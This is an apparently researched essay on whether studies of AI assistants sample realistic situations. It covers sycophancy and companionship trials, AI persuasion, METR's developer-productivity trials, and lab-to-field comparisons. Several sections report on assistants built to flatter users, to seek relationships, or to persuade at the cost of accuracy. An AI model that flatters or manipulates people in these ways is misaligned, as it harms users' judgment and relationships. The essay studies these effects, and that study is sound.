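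These tasks were varied, but they weren't the participants' own situations. Most involved no more than a few dollars, and the researchers supplied a draft of the first message. The chatbot also had useful information about many of the tasks. On those with a correct answer, the ordinary version improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. In a quarrel between sisters, the assistant has little information beyond what one sister tells it, so it may have less to offer that would change her first opinion.

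People's taste for flattery may depend on the situation too. In another experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people discuss a personal situation with sycophantic, neutral and challenging assistants, and 54.6% preferred the sycophantic one. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. People may want sympathy about a friendship but not about a stock fund. Or they may like a moderate amount of flattery, which the ordinary chatbot already provided.

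### Three weeks of personal dilemmas

In a longer trial, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no AI. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations over three weeks, each about a topic they picked from 16 prompts. At the end, people with the sycophantic assistant were almost as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than in the neutral group. They were also less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70), though they spent no less time with other people.

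Ibrahim and colleagues wrote the prompts around possibly unwise actions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because uncritical approval could be harmful there. This matches Björkman's recommendation that psychologists favor the situations that matter most, and it works well for testing whether flattery can change how people feel about their friends. But the researchers also suggest that small effects like the ones they found could add up across hundreds of millions of users. To estimate that total, researchers would need to know how often people bring such dilemmas to an assistant and what flattery does in the rest of their conversations.

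The group without AI completed surveys only at the beginning and end, and the published result for social satisfaction compares the flattering assistant with the neutral one. The result therefore doesn't show whether flattery lowered satisfaction or neutral conversations raised it.

### Companionship on a schedule

Loneliness and dependence develop too slowly to study in one conversation. In the trial that MIT and OpenAI ran alongside their analysis of emotional use in ChatGPT logs, participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report the trial in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to one of three kinds of conversation. One group could talk about anything. The other two got a new prompt each day, which was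 personal for one group ("Help me reflect on what I am most grateful for in my life") and impersonal for the other (such as how historical events shaped modern technology).

The researchers measured loneliness, socializing with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that harms other parts of life. In the March 2025 text, they report that personal conversations left people slightly lonelier but less dependent than open-ended ones, and that both chatbot voices had better results than text at average levels of use. In another version of the abstract, titled *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, they report detecting no significant effects from the experimental conditions.

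The March analysis adjusted for how long people talked, which is risky because the conditions affected how long they talked. People averaged 6.16 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.35 with text. Someone who talked for ten minutes by text was therefore more unusual than someone who did so by voice, and may have been lonelier to begin with in ways the surveys missed. Comparing people who talked for equal times undoes some of the balance that random assignment created. Given this and the second abstract, the trial is weak evidence that either the voice or the topic matters.

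The best-known result is that people who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. The researchers set only a five-minute daily minimum, and participants decided how much longer to talk. Usage time was the most voluntary part of the trial, but because participants chose it themselves, the result is only a correlation, and people may have talked longer because they were becoming lonely. Few went far beyond the minimum, since the average was 5.32 minutes.

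Participants received $100 for completing the study, and the researchers excluded anyone who missed three days in a row. Of 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 were in the final sample. The results would therefore leave out anyone who stopped using the chatbot because they found it dull or upsetting, as people can at home. Average loneliness fell during the four weeks, but the researchers point out that holidays or the season could explain the drop, because every group used a chatbot.

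*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) kept far more of its participants, with about 91% of those who started the conversations reaching the end. The researchers, from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, enrolled 2,028 British adults for conversations of five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted a Llama model's internal activity to create five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that actively sought a relationship. They randomly assigned half the participants to emotional topics and half to debates about UK policy, and each person chose from a list of 25.

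At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference was only 4 points. People with the relationship-seeking versions were still 6 points sadder when each week's conversations ended, and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. The versions did not differ detectably in their effects on emotional or social health. People who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Comparison with a separate group who had only one conversation suggests that this may be because the debates helped, not because the emotional conversations did harm. But the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to that group.

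Before the trial, 33% of the participants said they had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% said they did so daily. The researchers then had half of all the participants talk to an AI about emotional matters every weekday, a habit most of them didn't have and might never have formed. The trial is therefore more useful for predicting what could happen if such habits spread than for describing current users.

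At the end, 44% of people chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI. This was one of the few times in the month when they could decline to talk to it without missing a required session. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high as in the group that had only one conversation, though again people weren't randomly assigned to these groups. Sadness about the conversations ending also rose most in the final week. Some of that rise could be regret at losing a pleasant job that paid £12 an hour, but pay can't explain the difference between the warm and cold versions, since everyone was on the same terms.

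*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports a smaller trial that assigned 183 people to either talk to an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming. With so few people, the trial could have missed a modest effect.

### Taking the assistant away

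Researchers can also start with people who already use AI and ask some of them to stop. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), the people who stopped became less lonely than those in the control group. The reduction was larger for people with older ChatGPT accounts, but it didn't depend on how much time participants usually spent with AI each day.

A trial in which people give up AI for a period comes closer to representative design than the other trials, because nobody has to choose the situations. The comparison covers whatever people would have used AI for during that period, in the usual proportions. But the researchers can't tell which uses mattered, because participants give up help with spreadsheets along with late-night confidences. Participants also know they have given up AI, and may call a friend because they are in a study about it.

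In the paid trials, warmer or more personal chatbots had little effect on loneliness, but those trials mostly compared one chatbot with another and added a few scheduled minutes to people's existing use. The deactivation study removed use that people had chosen for themselves, perhaps at times when they would otherwise have talked to someone. This difference may explain the apparent conflict between the results.

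Surveys of regular users keep use voluntary but lack random assignment. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. It found that sustained companionship with chatbots predicted lower well-being, through less contact with people, but a bad year could have caused both the companionship and the lower well-being. Of the 439, 108 had stopped using chatbots. The main analysis counted their use as zero, whereas Fang and colleagues' rules would have excluded them.

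### Arguments that people didn't ask for

In experiments on beliefs, participants may supply the belief that the experiment tries to change. In a 2024 study by Thomas Costello and colleagues, people described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. An AI then tried to talk them out of it using evidence that addressed those reasons, rather than reasons a researcher had assumed. The conversations lowered their belief, and the effect lasted.

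*Just the Facts* (2026) found that the effect persisted when the researchers disclosed that the AI aimed to persuade, told it to inform rather than persuade, halved the length of its replies, or replaced the conversation with a single tailored message. The effect shrank substantially only when they told the AI to persuade without facts and evidence. An ordinary assistant that gives a short, factual answer might therefore have a similar effect on someone who asks about a conspiracy theory.

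But people who are sure that a government staged an attack have little reason to ask an assistant for the best evidence against their belief, and if they do discuss it, they may ask for help defending it. They can also stop reading if they dislike the first reply, whereas a paid participant has a reason to continue. The experiments show what happens when believers read good counterarguments, but not how often they would get them from an assistant in ordinary use.

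Researchers studying political persuasion usually choose the topic as well. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues in three experiments with 76,977 participants. With so many issues, any one issue hardly affects the average, but the whole set can still be unrepresentative of the political questions people bring to a chatbot.

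Whether these conversations are realistic depends on which real conversations they are meant to represent. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) notes that people already discuss politics with general-purpose chatbots, and that political campaigns reportedly use AI to exchange messages with voters. An AI instructed to argue for one side on a topic someone else chose is a reasonable stand-in for a campaign's AI, except that voters can ignore the campaign's messages. It is a worse stand-in for a chatbot that someone asks to explain a tax proposal. Hackenburg and colleagues found that training models to persuade made them up to 51% more persuasive but also less accurate. These findings are most relevant to AIs deliberately built to persuade.

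### Paid use and the situations people leave out

The trials in which people discussed their own lives left them different amounts of choice.

| Trial | Who chose the situation | When people used the assistant | Whether they could decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, own conflicts | Participant, within four types | Once, during a paid survey | Only by leaving the study |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, three weeks | Participant, from 16 prompts | Four sessions a week | Only by missing a session |
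| Fang and colleagues, open-ended | Participant | Every day | For up to two days in a row |
| Fang and colleagues, other groups | Researchers, with a daily prompt | Every day | For up to two days in a row |
| Kirk and colleagues, four weeks | Participant, from 25 topics in an assigned area | Every weekday | For one session a week |

Even when people can choose any situation, they can bring only those they remember and are willing to reveal. Someone who hurt a friend without noticing has no conflict to report. Someone who is having an affair or thinking about suicide may prefer to describe a dispute with a neighbor in a paid survey. Researchers also have good reason to steer people away from the most dangerous subjects, because they can't ethically assign a suicidal person to an assistant that agrees with everything. As a result, these studies are least likely to include the situations in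 which an assistant could do the most damage.

Paying people to use an assistant also changes who is in the average. Suppose that in a hypothetical population, 20% of people would take a quarrel to an assistant without being paid, and a flattering assistant lowers their willingness to apologize by 1.5 points. Suppose it lowers everyone else's by 0.5 points, because they care less about a chatbot's feedback. A trial in which everybody must use the assistant would find an average drop of 0.7 points. That is less than half the effect on the people who would use it unpaid. It is also more than twice the average drop across the whole population in ordinary use, which is 0.3 points because the other 80% don't take their quarrels to an assistant.

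Researchers can test whether people who want the assistant react differently. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people read each task and said whether they would rather talk to the AI about that task or a later one. The researchers honored the choice for 1% of participants so that everyone had a reason to answer honestly. The researchers found no sign that people wanted the AI more on tasks where it did less to make choices alike. Because people chose only between tasks, their answers couldn't show whether they would have used AI at all.

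A trial could test whether discussing a personal dilemma with an assistant affects people who want to do so differently from people who don't. Each participant would describe a dilemma, such as a quarrel, and choose between discussing it with the assistant and spending the same time on something else for the same pay. The researchers would give a small share of participants what they chose, randomly assign everyone else to one of the two activities, and report the effect separately for people who had chosen the assistant and people who had not.

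## Comparing laboratory results with field results

Researchers can also check a laboratory result by looking for the same effect in the field, where people ordinarily live and work. The lab-to-field gap is the difference between the laboratory effect and the field effect. Unrepresentative situations can cause this gap, but so can different participants, a newer AI model or another way of measuring success. Field studies usually change several of these at once.

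### The record in psychology

In 1999, Craig Anderson, James Lindsay and Brad Bushman compared laboratory and field results on 38 topics (Association for Psychological Science, *Great Results in the Psych Lab*). They used 21 meta-analyses, which combine many studies of the same question, to get an average laboratory effect and an average field effect for each topic. The two sets of averages correlated at .73 across the topics.

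Gregory Mitchell repeated the comparison in 2012 with 217 pairs from 82 meta-analyses. The overall correlation was about the same, but it varied a lot between fields. *How do occupational psychology lab experiments hold up in the real world?* (Fradera, 2012) gives correlations of .89 for occupational psychology, which studies people at work, and .53 for social psychology. In 14% of all pairs, the field effect was in the opposite direction to the laboratory effect. This happened in 2 of 71 pairs in occupational psychology and 21 of 80 in social psychology.

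Small laboratory effects were the most likely to reverse in the field. About 23% of them did, compared with 3% of the large ones. Some of these reversals are probably due to chance, since an effect close to zero can easily change sign in a new set of studies. But many of the effects in the trials of AI companions were also small, and a laboratory effect of that size is weak evidence even about the direction of the effect in ordinary use.

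A single experiment probably matches field results less closely than the laboratory averages in this comparison do. Each average covers many experiments, so the quirks of their test situations partly cancel out. Psychologists also tend to write meta-analyses about topics on which earlier studies succeeded. A single experiment with ten scenarios has neither advantage.

### Why a high correlation doesn't mean the effects match

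A correlation of .7 means that topics with larger effects in the laboratory also tend to have larger effects in the field. It does not measure whether the effects are the same size. If every field effect were exactly half as large as its laboratory counterpart, the correlation would be 1.

In some of the pairs of laboratory and field results from 1999, the field effect was about half the size of the laboratory effect. People's tendency to slack off when working in a group was 0.47 standard deviations in the laboratory and 0.25 in the field. The effect of violent media on aggression was 0.87 in the laboratory and 0.42 in the field. Other pairs agree less closely. Ingratiating behavior, such as flattery, improved the recipient's evaluation of the flatterer by 0.38 in university studies, but the field effect was −0.07.

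*Reconciling the Two Disciplines of Organisational Science* compares 203 pairs of work-related effects from the laboratory and the field. The average effect, expressed as a correlation, was .25 in the laboratory and .14 in the field, and the rank orders of the two sets correlated at .61. Mitchell found an average of .17 in both settings, possibly because that average included both positive and negative effects. If an effect of +.4 shrinks to +.2 and another of −.4 shrinks to −.2, both have halved but their average is still zero.

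Even if the averages match, they are little help to someone interested in one topic. The differences between Mitchell's laboratory and field effects had a standard deviation of .18, slightly more than the average effect. If a researcher finds an average-sized effect in the laboratory, the field effect could plausibly be zero or twice as large.

### Invented applicants and real votes

Until 2003 some Swiss towns held secret ballots on whether to grant citizenship to individual immigrants. Voters received a leaflet describing each applicant's age, sex, education, country of origin, years in Switzerland, language skills and integration. *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) compared those votes with a 2014 survey in which 1,979 citizens from the same towns decided on invented applicants described by the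 same seven features.

Each respondent saw one of five versions of the survey. The best one showed two applicants side by side in a table and asked for a decision on each. Its estimates of how much each feature mattered were within 2 percentage points of the real votes on average, and within 9 points at worst. In the real votes, applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were 15 to 19 points more likely to be rejected than similar Dutch applicants, and this version reproduced that difference almost exactly.

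The version that looked most like the leaflet was a much poorer guide to real behavior, though it gave the same information about the applicants. It described one applicant at a time in a short paragraph, and country of origin had no statistically significant effect on respondents' decisions. Respondents probably paid less attention to this version. In it, 72% of them accepted every applicant, compared with 56% in the best version.

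Even the best version of the survey underestimated how often people reject applicants. Hainmueller and colleagues used its estimates to predict that 21% of the actual applicants would be rejected, but 37% were. The mix of cases can't explain this error because the prediction used the actual applicants. The error may instead reflect the lack of consequences in a survey, respondents' wish to seem tolerant, or changes over the ten years between the votes and the survey. Researchers studying AI assistants could similarly be right that a confident tone makes people more likely to follow advice, but badly misjudge how many people follow it.

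The choice of participants also affected the results. The researchers gave one of the other versions of the survey to students and staff at a university in Zurich. Their average error was 7 points, compared with 4 for the townspeople, and the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants disappeared. Since the survey design was the same, this part of the gap comes from the difference in participants.

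### Reading the same mammograms twice

Radiologists allow an unusually close comparison because researchers can give them images they have already read at work. In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms they had read in the clinic, mixed with others they hadn't seen. The researchers had enriched the set, so it contained a larger share of unusual cases than a clinic would see. In the clinic, the radiologists performed better on average and differed less from one another than in the laboratory.

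Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, got a different result with ten expert readers in Australia. For each reader, they collected 200 examinations that the reader had reported in the previous five years. They aimed for ten cancers the reader had found, ten the reader had missed, 20 false alarms and 160 normal cases. Screening finds about seven cancers per 1,000 women, so a typical batch of 200 would contain one or two, but these sets contained up to 20.

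On these sets, readers tended to score higher in the test than they had in the clinic. Soh and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers found the opposite partly because clinic readers had extra help, such as computer-aided diagnosis or additional images, that the test left out. If so, the earlier gap came partly from the help available to readers, which is part of the situation but separate from the test images.

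The higher test scores may have a statistical explanation. Half of the intended cancers in each set were ones the reader had missed, so the readers' clinical record on these cases was far worse than usual. Unless a reader always misses the same cancers, they will probably find some of them on a second reading, just as an assistant may do better on its past failures if it tries again.

Soh and colleagues also separated the effect of the setting from the effect of missing information, which most comparisons mix up. Five readers read their own sets both in their usual clinic and in a laboratory, at least four months apart. Their agreement with their original reports was .72 and .73 in the two places, on a scale from 0 to 1, so the change of room apparently made little difference. Another five readers worked in the laboratory without the patients' earlier mammograms, which they would normally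 have had for comparison. This apparently made some difference, as their agreement was .69 and their confidence ratings differed significantly more from the original ones. When a further group of readers read the same set twice under identical conditions, the two readings agreed at only .77.

### A web server, company software and developers' own projects

The most informative comparisons involving AI come from programming. In an early experiment, Peng and colleagues asked programmers to write a basic web server in JavaScript. Those with GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code, finished in 56% less time than those without it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) argues that this task is unlike most software work, and that AI models have probably seen many similar programs in training, which gives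 the assistant an unfair advantage.

Studies of programmers' ordinary work have also found gains. Becker and colleagues cite increases of 14% to 51% in lines of code, code updates or requests to merge finished code. *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) says that company trials by Cui and colleagues found gains too, but that the results depended strongly on context. The work in these studies is realistic, but the outcomes are hard to interpret. An assistant can raise the number of lines by writing wordier code, and a programmer can raise the number of merge requests by splitting one job into three.

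Becker and colleagues at the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) tried to combine realistic work with a fixed outcome. They recruited 16 experienced developers who had contributed to large open-source projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real jobs on their project, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided whether AI was allowed for each job. The developers completed 246 jobs, which took about two hours each on average.

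Jobs took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still thought it had cut their time by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% cut, and machine learning experts 38%. Nobody had to use AI on the jobs where it was allowed, so the 19% is the effect of having the option to use it. The developers could have avoided the slowdown by not using AI, but they didn't realize it was happening.

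In Brunswik's terms, this trial sampled situations much better than the web server experiment did. The jobs came from real lists, the developers knew the code, and other people reviewed the results. But the reference class is narrow. It consists of jobs that highly experienced contributors wanted to do on mature projects, which had strict standards and averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Developers also had to split up any job that would take more than two hours. Becker and colleagues warn against concluding that AI is useless in other kinds of work. A beginner building a small website might well save as much time as Peng's programmers did.

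The gap between the two results can't be attributed to the artificial task alone, because the developers, tools and measures of time also differed. The age of the tools can't easily explain the direction of the gap, because Becker's developers mostly used a code editor called Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were much more capable than the early version of Copilot. With the same tool in both studies, the gap might have been even larger.

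### When developers keep their best tasks to themselves

The 19% slowdown was measured with tools from the first half of 2025. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first, and more than 800 jobs. METR (2026) reported in February that AI had reduced the time per job by 18% for the returning developers (95% interval: a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new ones (95% interval: a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). Both estimates suggest a speedup, but both intervals include zero.

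METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger, because the developers no longer submitted a fair sample of their work. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some jobs they didn't want to do without AI. One wrote of avoiding issues that AI can finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20. Other developers declined to take part, or failed to finish jobs after learning they couldn't use AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to do tedious work by hand.

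Suppose developers have ten jobs that would take equally long without AI, and that AI saves 10% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four. The average saving is 30%. If the developers keep three of the four jobs on which AI helps most out of the study, the average saving on the remaining seven is only 17%. Researchers who assign AI at random among those seven can measure its effect on them correctly, but their result will not describe the developers' work as a whole.

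The great strength of the first trial was that participants brought their own tasks, but this became a weakness once people strongly preferred one of the two conditions. The same could happen in a study of personal advice, where people who rely on an assistant for their hardest decisions may refuse to risk being assigned to make one without it.

Time was also harder to measure in the later trial, because a developer may do another task while an AI agent works, and it isn't clear how many hours to count for the first task. Some developers said that the quality of the code, or the amount of testing and documentation, depended on whether they could use AI, which a comparison of hours alone would not measure.

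METR has since tried giving every participant the same task, so that nobody can hold tasks back. In the pilot for *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make an AI training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. The pilot compares two assistants, so it doesn't show what either adds to a person working alone. Like the web server experiment, it has only one task.

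### AI changes which situations occur

People do different work once they have an assistant, which makes it harder to define a representative sample of tasks. METR distinguishes three measures of how much AI helps: the speedup on tasks people did before, the speedup on tasks they do now, and the increase in the value of their work.

Suppose a programmer has ten hours a week and, without AI, makes ten repairs that take an hour each. AI cuts the time for a repair to 54 minutes and the time to build a custom chart from five hours to half an hour. A chart is as useful as a repair, so the programmer stops making repairs and builds 20 charts a week. A researcher would measure a speedup of 1.1 times on tasks sampled from before the programmer had AI and ten times on tasks sampled afterwards, although the value of the week's work has doubled.

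The research group Epoch AI similarly points out that some code people write with AI would have taken so long to write by hand that nobody would have done it, so counting those hours as saved exaggerates the gain. Asking people about value instead of speed avoids this problem but depends on their judgment. In its May 2026 survey, METR (2026) asked technical workers about both, defining value as what they, their team or their leaders would find valuable. The 349 respondents put the increase in value at a median of 1.4 to 2 times. METR is skeptical of the size of these estimates, which is reasonable because developers in its first trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

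A gain for one person can also be lost at a later stage of the work. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used records of 300 million work events at 718 firms to compare how firms changed as they adopted AI at different times. Coding became more productive, but the firms' software output didn't rise to match. With AI agents, colleagues took longer to review code, left more comments and asked for revisions more often. A trial that stops timing when the programmer finishes would miss this extra review work. METR's trials counted the time developers spent responding to reviews, but the reviewers' time could still have gone up.

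The same problem applies to health advice. Someone who can ask a chatbot at any hour will probably ask about symptoms they would once have ignored. A sample of questions people used to take to a doctor would leave those symptoms out, while a sample of chatbot conversations would include many cases in which the person would otherwise have done nothing.

### Clinics and biology laboratories

In medicine, researchers can give doctors written cases to diagnose with and without a language model, or study a model in use with patients, as in the Penda Health clinics in Kenya. A written case contains information that someone else has already collected and selected. In a clinic, the doctor has to decide what to ask, and the model can use only what the doctor or patient tells it. The experiment with ten medical scenarios showed that a lot can go wrong when ordinary people have to give the model this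 information.

Laboratory and field results can also differ because the mix of cases differs. Suppose a model helps doctors avoid an error in one of every five difficult cases and makes no difference in easy ones. In a test made up entirely of difficult cases, it would lower the error rate by 20 percentage points. In a clinic where 5% of visits are difficult, it would lower the rate by one point, even though it helps just as much with each difficult case. The two results would be consistent, but a clinic trial would need a very large number of visits to detect the smaller effect.

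Laboratory and field studies can also measure different outcomes, which is another reason to compare them cautiously. Researchers can score a written case against an answer agreed in advance. In a clinic, they may count errors in the doctor's notes, changes in treatment or patients' recovery. A model could improve the notes without making anyone healthier, for instance because most of the patients would have recovered anyway. A written test that shows better diagnoses and a clinic trial that shows no change in recovery may therefore both be right.

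In biology, the gap is between answering questions and doing practical work. In a randomized laboratory study from 2026, 5.2% of participants with a language model completed the full workflow, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. A model's high score on a written biology test is therefore poor evidence that it will help people finish a long series of practical steps. But when so few people succeed, researchers can detect only a large difference. If 6.6% succeed with the internet alone, researchers need about 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that a model doubles the rate, far more than most such studies recruit.

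This study also can't be done in the field when the concern is deliberate misuse, because researchers can't observe a representative sample of people trying to cause harm. They have to make the laboratory version as informative as possible and rely on argument for the questions it can't answer.

### What differed in each comparison

The table lists what differed between the two halves of each comparison, apart from the setting. The two mammogram studies used other aids in a similar role instead of language models.

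| Comparison | Situations | People | AI or other aids | Free not to use AI | Duration | Outcome measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss survey and real votes | Invented applicants; real ones | Same towns, over ten years apart | None | Not relevant | One survey; repeated votes | Same decision, but only the vote had consequences |
| Mammograms, 2008 | Same images, in an unusual mix | Same radiologists | Possibly fewer in the test | Not relevant | Test session; ordinary work | Similar |
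| Mammograms, 2013 | Same images, with far more cancers than usual | Same readers | Same, except for earlier images in one condition | Not relevant | Test session; ordinary work | Same |
| Web server task and METR's first trial | One set task; 246 real jobs | Different programmers | Copilot; mainly Cursor with Claude | Yes in METR's trial | One task; several months | Time to pass automatic tests; time including changes after review |
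| Company studies and METR's first trial | Ordinary work in both | Different programmers | Different tools | Yes in METR's trial | Months in both | Amount of code or number of updates; time per job |
| METR's first and second trials | Real jobs in both, but fewer of those suited to AI in the second | 10 developers in both, 47 new | Newer tools in the second | Yes in both | Months in both | Reported time in both, less reliable in the second |

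None of the gaps in the programming comparisons can be attributed to situations alone. The studies in the first comparison differ in at least five ways. The company studies and METR's trial both used ordinary work, but their results point in opposite directions, which suggests that the outcome measure or the choice of people can matter as much as the tasks. METR's two trials are the closest match, but the later one combined newer tools, lower pay and missing tasks.

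The mammogram studies are better because the same people read the same images, but the test had a different mix of cases, and the readers knew that no patient was waiting for the result. More than one thing also differed in the comparisons of written quarrels with real ones and of blank chat accounts with used ones, so they have the same limitation.

### Gaps that come from publication

Published laboratory and field results can differ even when the true effects are identical. Journals are more likely to publish statistically significant results, and a small study reaches significance only if its estimate happens to be large. Laboratory experiments are often smaller than field trials, so this selection can inflate their published effects more.

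Suppose an assistant improves decisions by 0.20 standard deviations both in the laboratory and in the field. Suppose also that many teams run laboratory experiments with 180 people each, others run field trials with 1,600 people each, and journals publish only statistically significant improvements.

| | People per study | True effect | Share published | Average published effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
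| Laboratory | 180 | 0.20 | 27% | 0.38 |
| Field | 1,600 | 0.20 | 98% | 0.20 |

A reader would conclude that the effect nearly halves outside the laboratory, even though the whole gap comes from the unpublished experiments. Unpublished experiments might explain some of the shrinkage in the comparison of 203 work-related effects. Field trials can also be smaller than laboratory experiments, in which case the published field effects would be inflated instead.

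The comparison also depends on which studies people pair. Coppock and Green (2015) reanalyzed experiments that researchers had run in parallel in the laboratory and the field, and found a rank correlation of .73 between the results. They caution that researchers construct such pairs ad hoc and that selective reporting may distort the correlation. Someone who wants to show that laboratory results hold up can pair studies that agree, while a skeptic can pair the web server experiment with METR's first trial. That pair became well known because the results clashed, and pairs that agree get less attention.

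Researchers could reduce both problems by registering the laboratory study and the field study together before running either, and publishing both whatever they find. They would also have to decide in advance how to compare the results, since a speedup per task and an increase in merge requests have no obvious common scale.

### A design that could isolate the situations

Researchers could measure how much the choice of situations matters by varying only where the situations come from. For medical questions, they would first define a reference class, such as questions about new symptoms that adults in one country ask a chatbot. They would then draw 100 situations at random from records of such questions and have doctors write another 100 without seeing the sample. Editors would give all 200 the same format and length so that participants couldn't tell the two kinds apart.

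Each participant would then work through ten situations, five from each source, and a coin flip would decide whether the assistant was available for each situation. The participants, model, time limit and scoring would be the same throughout. The researchers would calculate how much the assistant helps with the written situations and how much it helps with the sampled ones, then take the difference between the two.

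Researchers could also vary the setting. Half the participants might work in a supervised session, while the other half receive their situations by phone over two weeks, answer whenever they like, and can consult other sources. The next table gives invented results for how much the assistant increases the share of correct decisions, in percentage points.

| | Written situations | Sampled situations |
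|---|---|---|
| Supervised session | 20 | 12 |
| At home over two weeks | 17 | 9 |

An ordinary lab-to-field comparison would give only the 20 and the 9, so the researchers couldn't tell what caused the 11-point gap. With all four numbers, they can attribute 8 points to the situations and 3 to the setting. If the last figure were 2 instead of 9, the setting would lower the result by 3 points with written situations and by 10 with sampled ones. There would then be no single way to split the gap into a part due to the situations and a part due to the setting, but the researchers would have learned that the setting matters more for the kind of question people really ask.

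The study would have to be large, because it measures a difference between two differences. Extending the earlier formula for scenarios as a random factor gives a squared standard error of roughly 2t²/m + 16s²/N for the gap between written and sampled situations, where m is the number of situations from each source and N is the total number of responses. With the earlier values of 10 points for t and 50 for s, ten situations from each source and 1,200 responses give a standard error of 7.3 points, almost as large as the 8-point gap. Using 100 situations from each source and 12,000 responses (for example, ten from each of 1,200 people) reduces it to about 2.3 points. This calculation treats the responses as independent, which is only approximately true when one person gives ten of them.

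None of the comparisons described here randomly assigned both sampled and written situations to the same people while keeping the model and outcome the same. Soh and colleagues' mammogram study comes closest, because five readers saw the same cases in two settings, but all the cases were real ones from clinics.

As with the ten medical scenarios, participants wouldn't feel the fear that comes with a real symptom, so the result would show the effect of choosing different situations without showing how living through them affects people.

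Programming would be an easier place to start, because developers regularly do jobs that other people have described. Researchers could draw 100 jobs at random from a project's records and have outside engineers write 100 more for the same code. They would assign both kinds to the project's developers, with and without AI. Since the researchers would choose the jobs, developers couldn't hold back the ones that suit AI best. Developers could still leave jobs unfinished when AI wasn't allowed, so the researchers would need to pay enough for completed work and report how many jobs they abandoned in each condition.
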